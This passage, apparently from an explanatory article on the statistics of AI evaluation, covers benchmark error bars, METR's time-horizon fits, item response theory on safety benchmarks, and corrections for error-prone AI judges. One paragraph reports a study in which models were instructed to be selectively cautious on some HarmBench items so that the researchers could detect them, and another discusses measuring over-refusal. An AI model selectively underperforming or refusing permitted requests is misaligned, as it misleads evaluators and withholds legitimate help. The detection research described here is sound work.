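- The regression-free estimate uses several trials per question and a different error bar for each estimand.
- The GLMM fits the random-difficulty model to the results.

For benchmark accuracy, NIST found that the simple average's intervals were much too wide, as expected when the questions are fixed. For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, all three methods gave similar scores. The simple average had the widest intervals, followed by the regression-free estimate and then the GLMM.

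The GLMM's extra precision depends on extra assumptions. If question difficulties form two separate groups, or if some questions are hard only for certain language models, a model that assumes a single normal distribution of difficulties can give intervals of the wrong width. NIST reports that GLMMs estimate uncertainty more efficiently "when well specified". The simulations can test coverage because the true accuracy is known, but it is unknown on the real benchmarks, so the agreement between the three scores does not confirm that the narrower intervals are wide enough.

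NIST says that GLMMs provide some ways to check their assumptions, and its examples use the fitted question difficulties. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the fitted difficulties. An evaluator can look for outliers or separate groups among the difficulties, or simulate new results from the fitted model and compare them with the real ones. A GLMM also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the language models averaged about 83%, but their answers to each question were more consistent on word problems about tables than on judging whether an argument is valid.

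### Hierarchical Bayesian models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute, extends this approach to several levels. Repeated answers belong to questions, questions to subdomains such as a single coding benchmark, and subdomains to domains such as coding or reasoning. Each level has its own average and spread, and the analyst gives every unknown quantity a prior. Partial pooling then moves the estimate for a domain with few results towards the average of the others. This gives usable estimates from fewer than 20 results per domain, if the domains are as similar as the model assumes.

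On a large dataset, a hierarchical model and textbook standard errors can give nearly the same intervals. In the first example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model's 95% intervals were 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. The textbook 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, are about 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues describe the conventional error bars as much narrower and potentially misleading, but they compared single standard errors with 95% intervals.

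The overall scores differ far more. The plain average over all questions is about 78%, because most of them are reasoning questions, while the hierarchical estimate is midway between the two domain scores. The hierarchical estimate has a different estimand, which an evaluator can also estimate by averaging the two domain scores.

Priors matter more when data are scarce. The prior for the spread between domains is half-normal with scale 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%, but coding and reasoning differed by nearly 1.8 in log-odds. Data from thousands of questions can outweigh such a prior, but data from twenty may not. If the spread were fixed at 0.1, the estimate for a domain with 20 questions and a score near 50% would keep only about 5% of the domain's observed distance from the common average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the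 priors beforehand to check that they are reasonable. They also check that the fitting program has converged, which shows only that the computation worked.

Their rule declares two models equivalent when the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This is unsafe on small samples. A model with very few results has a wide interval that may contain almost any narrower one, so the rule can declare two models equivalent when there is too little evidence to tell them apart.

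### Prompts, judges and temperature

Using a single judge or prompt wording for all 500 answers makes the whole benchmark one cluster. The clustered formula cannot measure how that choice affects the score, because the deviations from the average add up to zero when there is only one cluster.

Even a small correlation matters when all the scores share it. With m = 500, a correlation of 0.0024 between all pairs of scores gives a design effect of 1 + 499 × 0.0024 = 2.2, the same as a correlation of 0.3 within passages of five questions. But adding questions helps much less when the correlation comes from a single judge. Expanding the benchmark to 5,000 questions on 1,000 passages reduces the standard error from 2.7 points to 0.9 if scores are correlated only within passages. With one judge it falls only to 2.1, and no number of questions will bring it below 2.0.

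Messing measured these influences by running the same items through several prompts, judges and temperatures. In simplified form, with N items, V prompt wordings and M judges, the variance of the final score is

item variance/N + prompt variance/V + judge variance/M + item-by-judge variance/(N × M) + …

The item-by-judge term covers judges that disagree about particular items. More items reduce only the terms with N in the denominator.

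The safety test in his study used 141 responses from four language models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark that measures whether responses are unsafe. Differences between the three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreement about particular items for another 16.7%. The wording of the prompt alone contributed less than 0.5%, and temperature also had a negligible effect. In this test and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. If the corrected ones are right, a nominal 95% interval based on the usual ones covers the true value only about 64% to 44% of the time.

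Messing also used 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, with language models as judges in place of the human voters. He took the average over three judges and five prompts as the true value and computed ordinary confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt at a time. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but fell to 78% with 2,000. Intervals that included the variation across prompts and judges kept at least 95% coverage.

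The percentages do not carry over from one evaluation to another. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key and no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%, so adding questions was the best use of money until no more were available. The 2.7% depends on which prompts the analyst includes. Messing excluded a version that did not ask for a letter and so produced many cut-off answers. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges for tasks in which a model calls software tools, found that one judge's alignment varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures, while small wording changes could shift alignment by 1 to 5 points.

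The judge component in the safety test has a weakness of its own: it rests on three judges, which is again a case of too few clusters. Leaving out one judge at a time moved the judge-related share of the variance between 68% and 83%. The corrected interval also allows for judges outside the panel, and for an evaluator who cares only about the three in use it is too wide, with 99% to 100% coverage. (MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, paid Messing's salary for the study.)

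Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges would reduce the standard error of the safety test by 49%, at nine times the cost of using one prompt and one judge. Running all combinations of five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Averaging over judges does not remove an error that they all share. Removing that error requires comparing their judgments with correct labels.

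For AI agents, the harness, which is the software that supplies the tools and runs the loop of actions, has a similar influence. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 17 models in six harnesses. The leaderboard's intervals, which include only the variation between repeated runs, do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking. When the intervals also include the choice of tasks and how each model's performance varies with the harness, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

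## Fitted curves and latent ability scores

A model with the wrong shape can distort both an estimate and its error bar, whereas clustering affects only the error bar. The scores at risk come from curves that relate success to task length and from models that infer a hidden ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers.

### METR's time horizon

METR reports a 50% time horizon for each AI system it tests. This is the length of task at which a fitted curve puts the system's chance of success at 50%, and length means the time a skilled person needs. In March 2026 its suite had about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people from one second to more than 20 hours. They belonged to about 80 families of similar tasks. Each system attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The model is

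P(success) = σ( β × (ln h − ln t) )

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and t is the length of the task. METR fits two parameters for each system. The 50% horizon is h, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success requires β(ln h − ln t) = ln 4, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the multiplier is 0.099 and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes. With β = 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours. The first pair of values is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

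METR fits the curve by maximum likelihood, with less weight per task for large families, and uses a hierarchical bootstrap for the confidence interval.

The formula gives all tasks of the same length the same chance of success, which is clearly false. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At best, the curve describes the average success rate over tasks of a given length.

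### Failures on very easy tasks

In a note of 20 March 2026, METR examined how much the horizons depend on the statistical model and found that the curve also fits short tasks badly. The logistic curve predicts a success rate extremely close to 100% on very short tasks, but language models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. Each failure reduces the log-likelihood by −ln(predicted chance of failure), which grows without limit as that chance approaches zero.

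For a one-minute task and a horizon of 12 hours, the predicted chance of failure is 0.14% if β = 1 and 1.9% if β = 0.6. Each failure therefore lowers the log-likelihood by 6.6 under the steeper curve (β = 1) and by 4.0 under the flatter one, while each success lowers it by less than 0.02 under either. If the system fails more than about 0.7% of its attempts at one-minute tasks, the flatter curve fits the results on those tasks better.

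The flatter slope then changes the estimated horizon. Suppose the system succeeds on 66% of attempts at four-hour tasks. A curve through that point falls to 50% at 7.8 hours if β = 1, but at about 12 hours if β = 0.6. Results on much longer tasks would show which slope is right, but METR's suite had no tasks over 30 hours.

METR tested the effect by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and refitting the curve. Although the new results were strictly better, the headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. The 12-hour figure is an estimate of a pseudo-true value, which depends on the mix of task lengths in the suite, much as the Bradley–Terry scores depended on the match schedule.

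An error that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had worked in the same way. The fitting program maximised 10 × log-likelihood − β² instead of the log-likelihood alone. This penalty, a form of regularization, pulled the slope β towards zero. The flatter curve overestimates a strong system's 50% horizon, because most tasks are shorter than that horizon, and underestimates a weak system's, because most tasks are longer. The correction reduced recent models' estimated 50% horizons by up to 20%.

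### Alternative curves

METR tried eleven other ways to fit the Opus 4.6 results, which fall into five groups:

- Common slope: all AI systems share one β.
- Reliability ceiling: the predicted chance of success is multiplied by 0.995, so that even a trivial task has at least a 0.5% chance of failure. A second version also lets the chance of success vary between tasks of the same length.
- Other formulas: the Cauchy curve has much thicker tails and gives about 95% where the logistic formula gives 99.9%. The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, with failure at a task in the role of death.
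- Squared error: the fit minimises the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates, which limits the cost of a confident mistake.
- Non-parametric fits: a rolling average, a local regression, a spline (a smooth curve made of joined pieces) and a monotone fit follow the observed rates without a fixed formula.

For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. For Opus 4.6, the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level.

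METR compared the fits using leave-one-family-out validation: for each system and each family of tasks, it fitted the curve without that family and then predicted the system's results on it. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, since near-copies of them could remain in the data. The common slope gave the best predictions on both measures of error. METR's figures imply a 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 of about 8 hours 20 minutes under this model. An advantage of the common slope is that it also draws on other systems, whose horizons lie well inside the suite and whose results provide information about the slope that Opus 4.6's own results lack. But this validation checks predictions only for tasks in the suite, so it provides little evidence about the curve beyond 20 hours.

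All these parametric curves still assume that difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a spline that converts human time into difficulty. The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better under several proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for stating the true probability.

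### Private tasks and noisy task lengths

About 15% of the tasks in this suite were public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. When METR used only the private tasks, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.6 had succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for the previous model, Opus 4.5.

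Leakage is one possible explanation, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. These tasks are also optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is unusually good at in general. METR suspects that the fall shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. If so, the private-only figure is no more correct than the original, and the gap between them reflects sampling error.

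The task lengths are uncertain too. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it, or to a researcher's estimate if nobody did. It calculates that 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of about 3 of the true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of 4. A task is more likely to be among the longest on record if its error was upward, so the longest recorded lengths are mostly too long. This tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest systems.

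Nobody can remove the noise from the data, but an analyst can add more and observe the effect. SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", does this in four steps:

1. Estimate the amount of noise already in the task lengths.
2. Add random noise with λ times that variance, for several values of λ, and refit the curve to 200 noisy datasets at each value.
3. Fit a trend to the results. METR used horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(kλ).
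4. Extend the trend back to λ = −1, where the added noise would cancel the original noise. The corrected horizon is the observed horizon × e^(−k).

For Opus 4.6, the correction reduces the horizon by 36% to 7 hours 38 minutes, which corresponds to k ≈ 0.45. At that value, doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 57% on average. In individual simulations, roughly that much noise changed the horizon by anywhere from 0% to +150%. The correction's last step also extrapolates into a region where no data can exist. METR puts the likely reduction at 25% to 40% but cannot rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A cruder check, which caps all task lengths at 8 hours, lowers recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

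| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard logistic curve | 11 h 59 min |
| All results under 15 minutes changed to successes | about 9 h |
| One slope for all AI systems | about 8 h 20 min |
| SIMEX correction | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX | 5 h 20 min |

The SIMEX correction removes some of the disagreement between curves. METR applied it to four parametric curves, which had put Opus 4.6's horizon between about 8 and 12 hours. The corrected values range from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes.

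### How much the misfit matters

METR concludes that most reasonable variants stay inside the published confidence intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of model. Both statements fit the evidence, but the first is weaker than it sounds because the intervals can be very wide. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, and few alternatives could fall outside that. All five variants in the table are also in the lowest quarter of the interval, even on a logarithmic scale, whereas random error would have put some of them above 12 hours. The bootstrap cannot reveal this kind of bias because it resamples the tasks but keeps the same curve and recorded lengths.

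Another correction would raise the horizons. METR leaves out human attempts that failed, although someone who gives up after five hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which could undo much of the SIMEX reduction. Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's original paper, defends the exclusion in a post for METR, explaining that people often failed for reasons unrelated to a task's difficulty. He also writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5, officially 4 hours 49 minutes, is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

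Critics of the original chart pointed out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the leading horizons during 2025. If the tasks were independent and a system succeeded on half of them, the 95% margin for its success rate in that range would be ±26 percentage points. Fitting a logistic curve narrows the margin by using results on shorter and longer tasks, but the estimate then depends on the shape of the curve. The criticism is therefore sound for individual horizons. METR (2026) has since increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

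Some critics also raised a less convincing objection, that the logistic form makes exponential growth almost automatic. Measuring task length on a logarithmic scale matters more than the choice of formula. If task lengths were evenly spaced on that scale and reached far enough in both directions, any symmetric curve would put the 50% point at nearly the same place, which would depend only on the share of tasks solved. Kwa concedes that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit its upper and lower ends separately, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. He would prefer a monotone spline but says the suite had too few tasks to support one.

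The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. If an error multiplies every horizon by the same factor, it shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors that grow with task length, however, can change the slope. Kwa mentions that most of the longer tasks had no timed human attempts, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration during 2025. Problems at the upper end of the suite's range of task lengths also affect the newest systems most, and the results for those systems strongly influence any claim that progress has recently sped up.

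In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it had too few long tasks. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents robustness checks and diagnostics for the time horizon alongside METR's new results. Longer tasks provide the results that were missing beyond the 50% point, but task lengths will still be noisy wherever they are estimated rather than measured by timing human attempts.

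### Item response theory

METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance from human times. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human examinations, estimates difficulty from the test results themselves. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

P(system passes item) = σ(θ − b)

where θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The random-difficulty mixed model that NIST used is a Rasch model with normally distributed difficulties. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each item:

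P(system passes item) = σ( a × (θ − b) )

Discrimination (a) determines how sharply an item separates strong systems from weak ones. If a system's ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, the system has a 73% chance of passing when a = 1 and a 95% chance when a = 3.

The usual forms of both models assume local independence and a single dimension of ability. Local independence means that once we know a system's ability, its result on one item carries no further information about its result on another. When local independence fails, the error bar for θ is too narrow. With 100 items of discrimination 1 and a 50% chance of passing each, the standard error of θ under local independence is 1/√(100 × ¼) = 0.20. If the items are 50 pairs of duplicates, the correct value is 0.28.

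The assumption of a single dimension is more serious because the score means something different when the assumption is false. Suppose a safety test has 100 direct requests for harmful help and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text, all with a = 1 and b = 0. Model A has an ability of 2 on the first kind and 0 on the second, and model B has the reverse.

| | Expected passes, direct requests | Expected passes, copyright | Total | Total if the test had 150 direct and 50 copyright requests |
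|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 50% | 69% | 79% |
| Model B | 50% | 88% | 69% | 60% |

A one-dimensional fit gives models A and B the same ability, 0.8, and predicts a 69% success rate for both on each kind of request. Each prediction is off by 19 percentage points. With a different mix of requests, A would rank well above B.

An evaluator who reports only a total may be relying on a model without realizing it. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, show that if items are locally independent and the total contains everything the results can reveal about ability, the Rasch model must hold. Suppose two sets of results are identical except that one has a pass on item j and a fail on item k, and the other has the reverse. Their totals are equal, so the ratio of their probabilities cannot depend on ability, θ. This ratio is the odds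 of passing j divided by the odds of passing k, so the log-odds of the two items must differ by the same amount at every level of ability, as the Rasch model specifies. In the two-parameter model, the ratio changes with θ whenever the items' discriminations differ.

The result applies to total scores only when they are used to measure ability. The average score still estimates benchmark accuracy when the Rasch model is false, because benchmark accuracy is defined only over the items in the test.

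### Tests of the assumptions

Recent studies reject these assumptions for several widely used benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted two-parameter models to results from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks, and the fitted discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within each.

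They then estimated one ability per benchmark for each language model and looked for common factors. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. They call the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01). Ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look dangerous, correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on two tests of refusing harmful requests. Averaging such benchmarks partly cancels out the behaviour the average is supposed to measure. The number of factors is less certain, since one variant of the selection method retained only two.

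A single benchmark can have the same problem. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard includes HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether one tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. They hid 20% of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones, then repeated this with four other random splits. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome), where lower is better.

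| Model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, with a minimum chance of passing | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three dimensions: direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions: HarmBench's subject categories | 0.255 | 77% |

The second row is the fair comparison. The one-dimensional two-parameter model did worse than even the Rasch model (0.330), which is a special case of it, so its poor result probably reflects the fitting more than the number of dimensions. The three-dimensional model still predicted better than the second row's model in all five splits.

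Copyright items stood out most. Stewart and colleagues suggest that a model's results on them depend mainly on what text it memorised and only partly on its willingness to refuse. With those items removed, separating direct requests from those inside a scenario still reduced log-loss in every split, but only from 0.293 to 0.278. The case for a separate copyright score is therefore strong, but separating the two kinds of request may matter little in practice.

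They also looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when equally able test-takers from different groups have different chances of passing an item. The main test flagged 13 items when they matched 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal ability, but only one when they scored the three kinds of request separately. The single score may have produced the extra flags by combining different behaviours, or the developers' models may really differ in ways that the separate ability scores absorb. Models from one developer share training methods, and this clustering may have inflated the original 13. Two language-model judges graded all the answers, and any bias they share could affect the apparent dimensions.

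*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed capability test results for more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. It compared six possible structures, ranging from a single general ability to a bifactor model, which has a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark. The bifactor model predicted held-out responses best. Under every structure, some items remained related after accounting for the abilities, which violates local independence. Two structures more flexible than the bifactor model fitted the observed correlations at least as well but predicted much worse, so goodness of fit was a poor guide to predictive accuracy. Many of the entries are also modified versions of a few base models, and treating them as independent test-takers makes the results look more precise than they are.

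### What survives

Some uses of these models need far less than the full set of assumptions. An evaluator who wants a shorter test can use a fitted model to choose informative items, then check on other language models how well the short test predicts the full score. This check is valid even if the fitted model is wrong, but only for language models like those in the sample. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items, each chosen based on earlier results, were enough for several individual benchmarks and cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The discrimination estimates also need regularization, in this case priors that rule out extreme values. When the researchers fitted the model to a different half of the language models, the 25 HarmBench items that had seemed most discriminating kept 76% of their discrimination with regularization, but only 38% without it.

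A fitted model can also reveal unusual patterns, such as a system failing easy items but passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed language models to be extremely cautious on only some of the HarmBench items, then measured how improbable each response pattern was. This measure detected at least 80% of the selectively cautious models, but it also flagged 10% of ordinary models.

Truong and colleagues used a similar idea to find faulty questions. If every question becomes easier as a single ability rises, results on any two questions should be positively correlated, whatever the shape of the curves. A question that correlates negatively with others may have a wrong answer key or ambiguous wording. They flagged the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks and had people with relevant expertise review them. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of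 the flagged questions were flawed.

The method is less reliable on a test that measures several abilities. If those abilities conflict, as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones do, two good questions can have a negative correlation. A person makes the final decision, so the result is an unnecessary review. The method also misses some faulty questions. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 language models built by at least ten developers.

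Removing faulty questions can change a ranking considerably. Truong and colleagues cite an earlier revision of GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, that moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second. They also found faults in GSM8K themselves, many of them in the grading. On one question, the automatic grader accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong.

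## Correcting for graders that make mistakes

An evaluator can correct a score for grading mistakes without finding each one, as long as they know how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. For an AI judge, learning those rates usually means paying people to grade some of the same answers.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it passes an answer that is right. Its specificity is the probability that it fails an answer that is wrong. Both matter because the two kinds of mistake push the score in opposite directions. If the model's true accuracy is θ, the judge's pass rate is

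p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term is the share of answers that are right and pass, and the second is the share that are wrong and pass anyway. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

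Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 passes 70% of a model's answers. The corrected accuracy is 0.5/0.7 = 71%. The correction is small because false passes and false fails nearly cancel at this accuracy. With the same judge, a model that is right 90% of the time would score 83%, and one that is right 30% of the time would score 41%. The judge therefore shrinks a true gap of 60 points to 42. The shrinkage factor, here 0.7, is the denominator of the formula and is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are independent of the truth.

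Dividing by J undoes the shrinkage but also magnifies any error in the inputs. If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity only to within ±0.05, the true accuracy could be as high as 0.55/0.70 = 79% (if both are 0.85) or as low as 0.45/0.70 = 64% (if sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity is 0.75). This is called partial identification, in which data and credible assumptions narrow a quantity to a range. Running the judge on more answers would not narrow the range further, and sampling error adds more uncertainty.

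When the two rates come from answers that people have also graded, Lee and colleagues use the standard error

SE = (1/J) × √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ )

where n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-graded answers that were right and wrong.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs no model of the judge's mistakes. People grade a random subset of the answers, and the evaluator adds the average human-minus-judge difference on that subset to the judge's average on the rest. Because the subset is random, this difference is an unbiased estimate of the correction needed, whatever mistakes the judge makes.

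Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. On 200 more, drawn at random from the same source, people pass 74% and the judge passes 80%. The judge alone passes 8% of the 200, and people alone pass 2%. The estimate is 82 + (74 − 80) = 76%. The difference is −1 on 8% of the answers, +1 on 2% and 0 on the others, so its variance is 0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06² = 0.0964, and

SE = √( 0.82 × 0.18/10,000 + 0.0964/200 ) = 2.2 points

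The 95% interval is 76 ± 4.4, compared with 74 ± 6.1 from the 200 human grades alone. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 double-graded answers, so even unlimited further judge grades would only reduce the margin to 4.3.

With a poor judge, PPI can be worse than ignoring the judge. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.6 and the model is right half the time, judge and people disagree on 40% of answers, and the PPI interval is at least 26% wider than the one from human grades alone. A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by giving the judge an adjustable weight λ:

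estimate = human average on the subset + λ × (judge's average on the rest − judge's average on the subset)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the λ that minimizes the variance of the estimate. It is close to the slope of a regression of the human grades on the judge's grades. For the poor judge, the best λ is about 0.2, which makes the interval about 2% narrower than with human grades alone.

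The Rogan–Gladen estimate has the same form, with λ = 1/J, when the sensitivity and specificity come from the same subset. In the example, the judge passes 144 of the 148 answers that people pass and fails 36 of the 52 that people fail, so its sensitivity is 0.97, its specificity is 0.69 and J is 0.67.

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | – | 82.0% | ±0.8 |
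| Human grades alone | 0 | 74.0% | ±6.1 |
| PPI++ | 0.78 | 75.6% | ±4.2 |
| PPI | 1 | 76.0% | ±4.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.50 | 77.0% | ±5.4 |

The judge passed 82% of the large set and 80% of the subset, and the corrected estimates differ only in how they treat this two-point gap. If the subset is random, the gap is due to chance, and a small λ is best because it adds less noise. If the human-graded answers came from another source with lower accuracy, the gap is partly real. A true gap of one point then appears as only J points in the judge's averages, so the evaluator has to multiply the observed gap by 1/J to recover it.

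### Coverage and width

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen interval in simulations of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Each simulated study had 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-graded ones, and the true accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracies where the judge's mistakes happened to cancel. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every accuracy.

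They then estimated the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and treating the human votes as the truth. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the votes to calibrate the judge. Coverage was 95% to 99%, and the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 answers, of which people graded 1%, 5% or 10%. All the corrected 90% intervals had roughly the intended coverage, although the coverage of Rogan–Gladen intervals was often too high. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. Chen and colleagues also proved that, in large samples where the answers people grade are chosen at random, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen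 unless the judge is perfect.

An experiment on real Chatbot Arena votes covered three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 contests per pair and human votes for a random 10% of them. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

| Method | Coverage of the "90%" interval | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | from 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| PPI++ | close to 90% | 27 to 30 points |
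| PPI | somewhat above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |

PPI++ is clearly the best of these, but the comparison has no row for human votes alone. The textbook formula would give a 90% interval 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes in each split, so these weak judges seem to have added no precision.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for a Rogan–Gladen estimate to be more precise than human grades alone, even with unlimited judge grades and a model that is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, but GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges.

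They nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen to PPI because evaluators often reuse an old set of human-graded answers. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and a model is right 50% of the time, so the judge passes 60% of its answers. Suppose also that the human-graded answers came from an easier test on which 75% were right. The judge's mistakes cancel on that test, so it also passes 75%. PPI therefore makes no correction and gives 60%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct figure, (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 50%.

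The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled answers are a random subset of the answers under test, and in that case PPI++ is the better choice. Lee and colleagues allow the share of right answers to differ between the labelled set and the test set, but assume that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

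### Certifying that failures are rare enough

Some evaluations end in a decision, for example whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of answers that the judge flags. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of acceptable answers. A model exactly at the limit would have 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75% = 30% of its answers flagged, so a model passes if its observed flagged share is significantly below 30%.

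How far below depends mostly on how precisely the evaluator knows the judge's error rates. With 10,000 judged answers and known error rates, the cut-off for a 5% risk of wrongly certifying a model is 29.2%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of about 24%. If the error rates are estimated from 100 human-graded answers, 25 of them failures, the cut-off drops to 25.0%, or a true failure rate of about 19%. A test using only the 100 human grades would have a cut-off of 18%. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates therefore removes most of the potential benefit of the 10,000 judged answers.

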